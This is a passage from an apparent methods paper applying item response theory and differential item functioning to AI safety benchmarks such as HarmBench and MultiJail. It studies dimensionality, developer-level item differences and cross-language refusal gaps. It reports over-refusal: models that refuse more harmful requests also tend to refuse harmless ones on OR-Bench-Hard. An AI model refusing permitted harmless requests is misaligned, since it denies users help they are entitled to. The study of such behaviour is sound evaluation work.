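One reason for the gap may be that researchers see prompt effects as separate from invariance. Lin treats differences between prompt variants as a matter of reliability, to be handled by checking that scores stay stable, and reserves invariance for comparisons between models or between models and people. In a note to one table, however, Lin says that invariance may be needed when a study compares systematically varied sets of prompts. The reliability approach seems right for five paraphrases of the same instruction, because the differences are a nuisance and an average over the paraphrases is a sensible score. But a neutral and a cautious system prompt are meant to produce different behaviour, so an average over the two would not describe the model's behaviour under either.

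## HarmBench and seven other benchmarks: how many traits, and which items differ by developer

Every test of invariance starts from a factor model with a fixed number of traits, and the worked example assumed a single trait. Two 2026 audits checked that assumption on real safety data. In October, Stewart and colleagues asked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, and whether some of its items favour one developer's models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, from August, examined HarmBench and seven other benchmarks. Neither audit compared scores across prompt formats, but an evaluator needs to know what a benchmark measures in one format before comparing its scores across formats.

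### The two-parameter model

Both audits use the item response formula given earlier, known as the two-parameter logistic model (2PL) because each item has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The difficulty is the trait level at which a language model has a 50% chance of passing the item. If a request has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a language model with a trait of 1 passes it 73% of the time, and one with a trait of −1 passes it 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so the request separates the two language models far better.

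An item's information about the trait is $a_j^2P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of passing. At equal discrimination, a request that a model passes half the time provides 25 times as much information as one it passes 99% of the time. Benchmarks that nearly every model passes therefore rank models poorly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks and found that it still separated models near the ceiling. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their trait estimates ran from 1.19 to 6.06. But a score of 99.9% on that benchmark means one failure in 1,000 items, so the highest estimates must depend heavily on a few responses.

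The Rasch model simplifies the formula by giving every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model (3PL) extends it by adding a floor, a chance of passing that remains however low the trait is. In safety data, a lenient judge could produce this floor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared these versions on each of its eight benchmarks. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. However, Rasch scored better on seven under BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily. Adding a floor improved AIC, which penalises them less, only on HarmBench.

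Small samples make the discriminations hard to estimate. The same study split its language models in half at random, picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half, and refitted the 2PL to the other half. On average, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme values towards the middle raised that average to 76%. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested.

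### One trait is too few for HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues took item-level results for 81 models from HELM Safety. Three of the four datasets that might measure refusal of harmful requests were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench still separated the models well enough to analyse. Of its 398 usable items, 199 are direct requests, which HarmBench calls standard, 99 are contextual requests, which are embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

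The researchers hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted several item response models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden ones. They did this for five random splits. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual response. Lower log-loss is better. The last column below converts each log-loss into the typical (geometric mean) value of $p$. Guessing a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63, or a typical $p$ of 53%.

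| Traits assumed | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual response |
|---|---|---|
| One, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One, 3PL | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten, unnamed | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, by type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row makes a single trait look worse than it is. Rasch is a special case of the 2PL, so the best-fitting 2PL must fit the training data at least as well as Rasch. But the AIC values imply that the paper's 2PL fit worse, which suggests that the estimation went wrong. It is fairer to compare 0.322 for the best one-trait model with 0.258 for three traits, a comparison that Stewart and colleagues also stress.

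That gap is consistent but moderate. The three-trait model predicted better in all five splits and from every random starting point, and it raised the typical probability from 72% to 77%. But every split used the same 81 language models, so this consistency is weak evidence of how a different set of language models would behave. The floor had helped the one-trait model but no longer helped with three named traits. It may have been making up for the missing traits more than for lenient judges.

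The data rule out a single trait but don't determine how many there are. When any item could depend on any trait, models with two to ten traits predicted about equally well. Three named traits predicted better than three unnamed ones, probably because assigning each item to one trait in advance leaves far fewer quantities to estimate (1,039 rather than 2,631). *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used knowledge test, gives another reason to name the traits in advance. Traits named in advance form a hypothesis that the data can reject, whereas traits found by an open-ended search are a product of the analysis.

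Copyright requests account for much of the separation between traits. The trait behind standard requests correlated at 0.785 with the one behind contextual requests, but at only 0.451 with the copyright trait. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, and much less on whether it recognises a request as harmful. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) supports this separation with data from 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks. Without labels for what each benchmark measures, it found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's standard and contextual items aligned with safety, while its copyright items leaned towards general reasoning.

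Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison. Separate traits for standard and contextual requests gave a log-loss of 0.278, against 0.293 for a single trait, and did better in all five new splits. This advantage is small, and the single-trait model was the same 2PL that had fitted the full benchmark badly. Some of the separation could come from prompt format, because standard and contextual items differ partly in how they present a request. But the two sets also contain different requests, so measuring the effect of format would require an experiment that puts the same request in both forms.

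If an evaluator fitted one trait to HarmBench under two system prompts, the model would therefore fit neither set of responses well, and the configural step could fail for reasons unrelated to the prompts. Fitting three traits or testing each type of request separately would be better. One trait may be enough for a more uniform set of requests, as seems to be the case for MultiJail, which contains harmful requests in ten languages.

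A close match between trait estimates and raw scores doesn't show that a benchmark measures a single trait. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one trait to each of their benchmarks, including HarmBench, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.97 or more with the rankings by raw score. A high correlation is almost inevitable because both rankings are based on the same passes and failures. The researchers caution that safety may not be a single trait.

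### Testing each item for differences between developers

The Mantel-Haenszel test checks an item for DIF by sorting models into bands with a similar tendency to refuse and comparing the groups only within each band.

Suppose that 80 models answer one harmful request, 40 from each of two developers. In the upper band, 18 of 20 models in group 1 refuse and 12 of 20 in group 2. In the lower band, the figures are 10 of 20 and 4 of 20. The odds of refusing in the upper band are 18 to 2 for group 1 and 12 to 8 for group 2, or 9 against 1.5, so the odds ratio is 6. In the lower band the odds are 1 and 0.25, and the ratio is 4. The test pools the bands with the formula

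$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s},$$

where $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the numbers of group 1 models in band $s$ that refused and complied, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are the same for group 2, and $N_s$ is the total in the band. Here

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{18\times 8/40+10\times 16/40}{2\times 12/40+10\times 4/40}=\frac{7.6}{1.6}=4.75.$$

A value of 4.75 means that, among models of similar overall strictness, the odds of refusing are nearly five times as high for group 1 as for group 2. A value of 1 would mean no difference.

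Stewart and colleagues also ran a logistic version, which uses the estimated trait $\hat\theta_i$ directly instead of cutting it into bands:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{ij}=1)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\hat\theta_i+\gamma_jG_i.$$

$G_i$ marks the developer, and $\gamma_j$ is the difference that remains after allowing for the trait. $\gamma_j$ is a log odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 4.75 corresponds to a $\gamma_j$ of about 1.56. An analyst can add a trait-by-group product term to find items that favour one group at low trait levels and the other at high levels. Mazor (1993), in *An investigation of the effects of conditioning on two ability estimates*, counts this as an advantage over Mantel-Haenszel, but the HarmBench audit did not include the term.

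A test that wrongly flags 5% of sound items would produce about 20 false alarms among 398 items. To guard against this, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which no item favoured either developer. They recorded the largest statistic in each set and flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima. The table gives the results for 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. The last column shows the counts under a looser item-by-item cut-off.

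| Trait used for matching | Items | Mantel-Haenszel, strict | Logistic, strict | Mantel-Haenszel, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 398 | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| Standard only | 199 | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Contextual only | 99 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Copyright only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The main test flagged 13 items when the researchers matched models on one overall score, but only one when they matched models separately on each type of request. With a looser cut-off, the count fell from 94 to 50, where chance alone would give about 20. Narrower matching therefore removed most of the largest differences but left more small ones than chance would explain.

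Average pass rates would not have revealed the item differences between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the two averages were almost equal, at 86.6% and 88.9%. The comparison of closed and open-weight models had the opposite pattern. Closed models passed 77.6% of items and open-weight models 50.7%, yet no single item crossed the strict cut-off on any matching score. Both groups include many developers, whose individual differences may cancel out.

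### Why the choice of matching score matters

The disappearance of the flags has two plausible explanations, with different consequences for anyone comparing the developers.

One possible explanation is that matching on the overall score paired models that weren't really alike. Suppose a benchmark has 300 dangerous requests and 100 copyright requests. A model from developer X refuses 210 of the dangerous requests (70%) and 90 of the copyright requests (90%). A model from developer Y refuses 250 (83%) and 50 (50%). Both refuse 300 requests in total, so the test treats them as equally strict. If other models from the two developers follow this pattern, the test will flag copyright items as favouring X and dangerous items as favouring Y, even if every item measures its own trait in the same way for both. Matching on the copyright score alone would compare X's model with models that refuse about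 as many copyright requests, and the apparent bias in the copyright items would go away.

Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, note that differential item functioning (DIF) can result when items measure different mixtures of abilities. Mazor gives the example of an arithmetic test with a few word problems. Matching pupils on the total score mostly matches them on arithmetic, so the word problems may look biased when the groups differ in reading.

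Mazor also measured how bad the problem can get by simulating 66-item tests with 1,000 people in each group. The groups were equal on one ability and one standard deviation apart on another. On a test with 48 items for the first ability and 16 for the second, matching people on total score wrongly flagged about half of the sound items when those 16 items discriminated strongly. Matching on a separate score for each ability cut the false alarms on that test by 50% to 98%.

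Separate scores were less reliable when items drew on both abilities. If the items for the second ability discriminated weakly, separate scores usually produced more false alarms than the total did. In one such test where one group was ahead on both abilities, false alarms rose from about 3 of 64 sound items to 14 or more. Separate scores also missed up to 10% of the items that Mazor had deliberately made unfair. HarmBench's copyright items look fairly distinct, but its standard and contextual items overlap considerably, so narrower matching may not give the right answer for HarmBench, even with the simulation results.

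The other explanation is that narrower matching absorbed a real difference. Suppose developer X trains its models to refuse every cybercrime request more readily than their general strictness would predict. A cybercrime score built from those same requests will be higher for X's models, so after matching on it, the difference no longer shows up in any single request. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't treat the missing flags as evidence that the developers are alike. When they matched on seven types of harm instead of three types of request, the main test still flagged items only in cybercrime. It flagged two items there and the logistic version flagged four, so the developers differ unevenly within that category.

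Whether an absorbed difference counts as bias depends on the construct being measured. Extra strictness about cybercrime distorts a measure of general refusal but belongs in a measure of cybercrime refusal. An evaluator could learn more by matching models on cybercrime requests from a different benchmark, so that the items under test don't contribute to the matching score.

Band width also matters, because models from the stricter group may still be stricter than the others in a broad band, which can look like DIF. Socha, DeMars and colleagues (2015), in *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure*, recommend narrow bands wherever feasible, together with purification, which means removing flagged items from the matching score and running the test again. According to a 1989 Educational Testing Service report, *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential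 Item Functioning Coincide?*, outside the Rasch model the test can indicate DIF between groups of unequal ability even when an item works identically in both.

The HarmBench audit used three broad bands because 32 models are too few to fill many more. Its simulations used the same bands and developer labels, so the cut-off should reflect these distortions and offset them to some extent. But the audit simulated responses for the overall score from a one-trait model, which is inconsistent with its own results. The 13 flags are best read as further evidence that one score doesn't describe the 32 models well.

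### What 21 and 11 related models can support

With three bands, each band contains an average of seven OpenAI models and fewer than four Anthropic models. If one Anthropic model changes its answer, the Anthropic pass rate in that band can shift by 25 percentage points or more.

The uncertainty is large even without bands. Suppose 19 of the 21 OpenAI models (90%) and 7 of the 11 Anthropic models (64%) pass an item. The odds ratio is 5.4, but its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 37, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The strict cut-off is even harder to reach, so an item without a flag may still work quite differently for the two developers.

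The models are also not fully independent. The 11 Anthropic entries include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning, so there are nine distinct models. Three of the 21 OpenAI entries are versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stewart and colleagues note that such clustering may inflate the differences between developers. The newest models in the audit date from November 2025, so it can't show whether the same items would stand out among current models.

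Scoring could also cause some of these differences. One of the two judges was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is also among the 21 tested. If it graded replies in a familiar style more generously, that alone could make some items favour OpenAI. Regrading the 13 flagged items with a judge from neither company would take little work and should come before any claim about how the developers train their models. With samples this small, the test is most useful for choosing which replies to read.

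Larger samples exist for capability tests. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five model families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks with 1,823 to 5,000 models each. They split the models into two halves, keeping each uploader's models together, and estimated DIF separately in each half. Between 32% and 39% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. Splitting 11 Anthropic models this way would leave five or six in each half, too few for a useful check.

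They also tested whether the differences affect rankings, by rescoring models on the half of the items with the least differential item functioning. Overall rankings barely changed. But among pairs of models from different families that started within one percentage point of each other, between 31% and 47% swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random selections of the same number of items. On the fifth benchmark, swaps were no more common than with random selections.

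The cause of these differences remains unclear. Two language-model annotators compared 250 high-DIF items with similar items that had less DIF, and no content feature reliably distinguished the two groups. Zheng and Yang allowed for many dimensions of ability, up to 128 on some benchmarks, but don't claim to have removed every real difference in capability. Testing more models makes the estimates repeatable without solving the matching problem.

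### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* moves from the items in one benchmark to the relations among several. Its researchers tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks and fitted a separate 2PL to each, which gave every language model up to eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score on every item used. (The study also uses the fitted 2PL to detect models that a system prompt has told to be unusually cautious.)

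A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance in the trait estimates and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Only the three-factor model had a comparative fit index above the usual standard of 0.95.

| Factor | Benchmarks | What the benchmarks reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Refusing harmful requests; for OR-Bench-Hard, answering harmless ones |
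| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Truthful answers; refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests; handling harm that depends on context |

The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for the first two. One check for the number of factors kept three and another kept two. When the researchers fitted multidimensional models directly to all the items, BIC favoured two traits. They conclude that at least two traits are well established.

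The scoring method may also have shaped the third factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score by string matching, which looks for set phrases in a reply. A model that declines in unusual words could do badly on both, regardless of how it handles the requests' context. Their correlation of 0.58 might therefore reflect the wording of refusals as well as a trait. Regrading both benchmarks with a language-model judge would test this. Either way, the third factor and the truthfulness factor are fragile because each rests on only two benchmarks.

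A benchmark's stated purpose does not reliably predict which group it falls in. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are both meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, but neither falls in the same group as HarmBench. *BenchMIRT* reports a similar mismatch for BBQ, a test of social bias that many suites count as a safety benchmark but that correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning.

The clearest result is that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal). Trait estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.77 and −0.67 with those from OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The trade-off is not complete, since correlations of that size leave roughly half of the variance unexplained, and some models do better on both kinds of request than their strictness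 would predict.

### Adding the scores together

Because of these correlations, an average score can hide important differences between models. Suppose model A scores 90% on HarmBench, 88% on SORRY-Bench and 40% on OR-Bench-Hard, while model B scores 75%, 73% and 70%. Both average 72.7%, although A refuses 60% of the harmless requests and B refuses 30%.

An average can also reward indiscriminate refusal. If a new system prompt raises a model's refusal rate by 12 percentage points on harmful and harmless requests alike, the model gains 12 points on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and loses 12 on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average rises by 4 points because two of the benchmarks reward refusal and only one penalises it, though the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

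Part of the signal cancels out in such an average. The three benchmarks have a mean pairwise correlation of −0.18. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 25 well-chosen items to reproduce the ranking of models by the three-benchmark average, and got a rank correlation of 0.79. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score meant more refusal on all three benchmarks, raised the mean pairwise correlation to 0.78 and the rank correlation to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 randomly chosen items, a larger gain than any method of choosing better items gave.

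The reversed average is more consistent, but it measures strictness and would be a poor proxy for safety. Model A would score 79.3%, model B 59.3%, and a model that refused every request 100%. No choice of sign makes the three benchmarks measure both protection from harm and usefulness on harmless requests.

The researchers recommend reporting abilities separately when benchmarks measure different ones, and justifying the weights in any total score. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can still rank overall safety for some purposes. These positions are compatible if we treat the composite as an index, like a consumer price index, whose parts need not rise and fall together. A company might reasonably decide that one wrongly answered request for a weapon matters as much as 50 wrongly refused harmless questions, and weight its scores accordingly. But such an index does not measure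 a single latent trait, so measurement invariance is not defined for the total. An evaluator who wants to compare the index across system prompts has to test each part separately.

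## MultiJail in ten languages: separating model, language and item

Multi-group item response theory places several test conditions on one scale but lets the same item be harder in one condition than in another. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare refusals of harmful requests in ten languages. Translation changes an item's wording but should keep its intent, so the same method could be used to compare prompt formats instead of languages.

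Their main benchmark, MultiJail, has 315 requests, each in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four randomness settings, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, for about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as safe. On a sample of 300 responses, its safe or unsafe labels matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time. The models are mostly small, fast ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer generations have since replaced.

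Every configuration answered in every language, so each language group contains all 61 configurations. Stewart and colleagues decided against multi-group item response theory for HarmBench because they grouped by developer and could not show that such small groups were enough to estimate each item separately.

### The equation, term by term

The chance that configuration $j$ gives a safe reply to item $i$ in language $L$ is

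$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL})=\sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\big]\Big).$$

The first bracket describes the model and the second describes the difficulty of the request. The discrimination $\alpha_i$ has the same value in every language. English is the reference language, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero for English.

| Term | Meaning | Pattern in the data that points to it |
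|---|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | Robustness of the model in English | The model gives safe replies to more English items than others do |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | Model-by-language deficit (or gain, if positive) | One model changes more than the others between English and $L$ |
| $\beta_i$ | Difficulty of the item in English | Many models fail the item in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | Difficulty of the language | Most models fail more items in $L$ |
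| $\tau_{iL}$ | Item-by-language gap, which is the DIF | One item changes more than the others between English and $L$ |

If $\alpha_i=1$, $\theta_j=1$ and $\beta_i=0$, the model gives a safe reply in English 73% of the time. If the rate in Swahili is 50%, the difference between the brackets has fallen by 1, which could mean $\delta=-1$, $\gamma=1$ or $\tau=1$. The other responses help to identify the cause. If this model does worse on all Swahili items while the other models don't, the cause is $\delta$. If all models do worse on this item only, it is $\tau$.

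When all models do worse on all items, the data leave two ambiguities. One is that raising $\gamma_L$ by any amount and lowering every $\tau_{iL}$ by the same amount gives identical probabilities. This common shift was also a problem for the factor model. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a simpler two-group version with at least three items, this shift is the only ambiguity that would remain with unlimited data.

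The extra term $\delta$ in the MultiJail equation creates a second ambiguity. Raising $\gamma_L$ and every $\delta_{jL}$ by the same amount also leaves the predicted responses unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the responses whether Swahili is a harder language or models are weaker in Swahili on average, and only the prior distributions divide the effect between the two terms. Comparisons between models in one language are unaffected because the shift is the same for every model.

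### Fixing the scale with anchors and a sparsity prior

Anchor items address the first ambiguity. If an item's $\tau$ is known to be zero, any change in its difficulty must come from elsewhere. A bad anchor also fixes the scale, but in the wrong place. Wallin and Huang's 2026 review *Differential Item Functioning* gives an example with five items. The first three work identically in two groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. An analyst who assumes the fifth item is sound and uses it as the anchor will conclude that the first three are harder for the second group by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2. The second group's average trait will also look 0.8 too high. Every response has the same probability under both accounts, so no check of fit would reveal the mistake.

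Zhang and colleagues used the data to choose their anchors. They first dropped items that models answered safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. For the rest, they compared each item's estimated difficulty and discrimination in English with those in each other language, using a statistic called Lord's chi-square. The 40 items with the smallest average differences became the anchors. A tight prior kept the anchors' $\tau$ values close to zero without fixing them there.

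The usual method, iterative purification, left no anchors here, because hardly any item behaves identically in ten languages. Without the filter for extreme items, it found anchors, but they covered too narrow a range of difficulty. The estimates of $\gamma$ and $\tau$ correlated at 0.94 in absolute value, so the analysis could barely distinguish a hard language from a set of hard items.

The other items received a horseshoe prior, which pulls most $\tau$ values strongly towards zero but allows a few to stay large. This prior reflects a sparsity assumption that most items work alike and only a few show DIF. It reduced the correlation between $\gamma$ and $\tau$ to 0.08, from 0.19 under an ordinary normal prior.

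Sparsity can fix a scale even without anchors. In the five-item example, an analyst could choose the shift that minimizes the total absolute DIF. With equal discriminations, that shift is the median of the item differences, which is zero here, the right answer. Chen and colleagues prove that this rule works whenever more than half of the items are free of DIF. With unequal discriminations, it is enough that the DIF-free items hold more than half of the total discrimination. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) extends the rule to many groups to rank countries on school tests, and notes that it tends to require less than an alignment method based on the same kind of loss. But every version still needs an assumption. As *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) points out, pervasive DIF is hard to distinguish from a real group difference.

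Zhang and colleagues tested their anchor selection on simulated data in which they knew which items had DIF. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF.

| Items with DIF | DIF in both directions equally | DIF all in one direction | Mix of directions and sizes estimated from MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
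| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

When half of the items shifted by 0.46 in the same direction, the method did worse than choosing anchors at random, which would give 50% bad anchors. If the anchors alone set the scale, 60% bad anchors would misplace the language's difficulty by about 0.28, a large error when the estimates of $\gamma_L$ are no bigger than about 0.7. The DIF values in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because they came from an analysis that had already used these anchors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and describe the anchors as comparatively invariant.

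### What the decomposition found

Earlier studies had found models less safe in languages with little training data. But here, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of one model behave almost identically, so it is more informative to count one configuration per model. On that count, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English. Grok's models gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

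Failure to understand the requests probably doesn't explain why Grok seemed safer in Bengali. An audit of its replies in English and three low-resource languages found signs of incomprehension in 2.2%, and correcting for these changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. Another possible explanation is that requests written in English work best in English, but that should affect all models, and GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but this group had gained eight GPT configurations and lost eight Grok ones. The models that show the reversal therefore seem to depend partly on the items.

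The item-level gaps were largest in the languages with the least training data. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor items had a $\tau$ larger than the overall effect of the language, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Estimates of $\tau$ from two random halves of the data correlated at 0.90, so the estimates are not mainly noise.

Some of the largest gaps came from mistranslation. A request for help with hot-wiring a car became a Bengali question about warming one up, with a $\tau$ of 8.2. The judge counted only 43% of the replies as safe, but explaining how to warm up a car is not a safety failure. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. In both cases the translation changed the item's meaning, just as a system prompt saying that the user is a security professional might change the meaning of a request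 for malicious code.

Across all items, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. This is compatible with the bad examples because a few extreme errors have little effect on a correlation over thousands of item-language pairs. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations as poor or unintelligible. They also examined 30 items with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in $\tau$, so most of it is stable but unexplained.

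The choice of reference language also affects which items show the largest gaps. When the researchers refitted the equation with each of the other nine languages as the reference, English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations, but the lists of the 100 largest gaps changed much more. On average, two such lists shared about 55 of their 100 entries (an overlap score of 0.38). An evaluator who wants to repair the worst items should try more than one reference language.

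### Predicting a language that the fit has not seen

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the equation predicts responses left out of the fit. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Left out of the fit | Equation with $\tau$ | Equation without $\tau$ | Best simple average |
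|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the responses | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| A whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| A whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The 0.875 for an unseen language shows that a model's robustness and an item's English difficulty carry over well between languages. It is not evidence for the DIF terms, because an unseen language has no estimated gaps, so removing those terms leaves the figure unchanged. The simple averages were also weak baselines, since none of them combined a model's overall rate with an item's rate in the other nine languages.

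AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, and it would hardly change if a new language made every response less safe by a similar amount. So a high AUC doesn't mean the equation can predict the refusal rate in a new language or under a new system prompt.

### One trait or several

The equation gives each model a single robustness value, $\theta_j$. To justify this, Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis and compared the first two eigenvalues, which measure how much of the items' variation each component captures. The first was 7.37 times the second, above their cut-off of 3, so they concluded that safety is primarily one-dimensional. However, the HarmBench audit needed more than one trait, and the study of eight benchmarks found at least two.

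The criterion accounts for part of this disagreement, because a large ratio between the first two eigenvalues shows that there is a strong common trait but can't rule out a second. Suppose a test has two large sets of items, equal in size, and each set measures a different trait. If all the items measure their traits equally well and the traits correlate at $r$, the ratio is close to $(1+r)/(1-r)$. With a correlation of 0.785, as between the traits for HarmBench's direct and contextual requests, such a test would have a ratio of 8.3 and would pass as one-dimensional. Two traits correlated at 0.76 would produce MultiJail's ratio of 7.37.

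Stewart and colleagues used a stricter check, comparing HarmBench's eigenvalues with those of random data that had the same pass rates. Several eigenvalues after the first were larger than expected by chance. Criteria for the number of traits can differ widely even on a single dataset. For the items in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, BIC selected two traits, prediction for unseen models was still improving slightly at four, and a test against shuffled data allowed up to 22.

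Item content explains another part. MultiJail has no copyright category, and copyright requests caused much of the separation on HarmBench. Among HarmBench's other types of harm, correlations between traits were generally 0.65 to 0.85. The eight-benchmark study also included a test of truthfulness. Its truthfulness factor had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so a collection that includes both is very unlikely to be one-dimensional.

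The choice of models may also have made MultiJail look simpler than it is. Grok's configurations gave unsafe replies between 5.3% and 28.1% of the time, while no configuration from another family exceeded 11.8%. If the weakest Grok models fail many items that all the other models pass, those items will correlate strongly whatever their topic, and the first component will explain more of the variance. The 61 configurations also amount to little more than 16 respondents, too few to reveal many traits. Since the data are public, repeating the factor analysis without Grok would be a simple test of its influence.

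Repeated sampling matters less, though sampling each model only once can hide a strong trait. In a simulation with only one trait, the first component captured 24% of the variance when each model answered once and 73% when it answered ten times. This might help explain why the ratio was only 3.31 on XSafety, where each configuration answered once. But on HarmBench, extra traits improved predictions of held-out responses, which random changes in answers would not do. In the eight-benchmark study, each model also answered once, but each trait estimate used about 200 items or more, which averages out much of the noise.

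The results suggest that refusals of ordinary harmful requests reflect one strong trait and some smaller ones. A single $\theta_j$ is a reasonable simplification for MultiJail, but some of the gaps in $\tau$ may reflect the smaller traits. In a separate analysis of the $\tau$ values, a second component loosely separated Chinese, Arabic and Italian from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

### DIF on translated capability tests

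Item-level gaps also appear in translated tests of ability. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 open-weight models on the mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on the general knowledge questions of Global MMLU in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors and tested the rest for DIF relative to English.

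On average, 48.3% of the tested items on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU showed significant DIF. The rates for single languages ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili, both on Global MMLU. These percentages exclude the anchors. If the anchors have no DIF, about 36% of all MGSM items have it, which is compatible with the assumption that most items work the same way across languages. By the same calculation, about 52% of all Global MMLU items have DIF for Swahili, so the assumption probably fails there.

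The MultiJail percentages are not directly comparable with the other study's results. They count only items that became harder, without a significance test, and are based on estimates that the horseshoe prior had already shrunk. In both studies, however, Swahili is among the languages with the most DIF.

Dhar and colleagues also found that items kept much of their difficulty ranking across languages, but their discriminations had an average correlation of only 0.10 between languages. Within one language, estimates from two halves of the models correlated at about 0.61, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement between languages. Zhang and colleagues' MultiJail equation assumes that each item has the same discrimination in all ten languages. In their own check with logistic regression, non-anchor items showed signs of a changed discrimination in an average of 5.6 of the nine other languages,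 and anchors in an average of 3.0. Some of the difficulty gaps the equation estimates may therefore be changes in how sharply items separate models.

### Putting system prompts in place of languages

For prompt formats, the equation needs only a new index, $f$:

$$P(\text{refuse}_{ijf})=\sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jf})-(\beta_i+\gamma_f+\tau_{if})\big]\Big).$$

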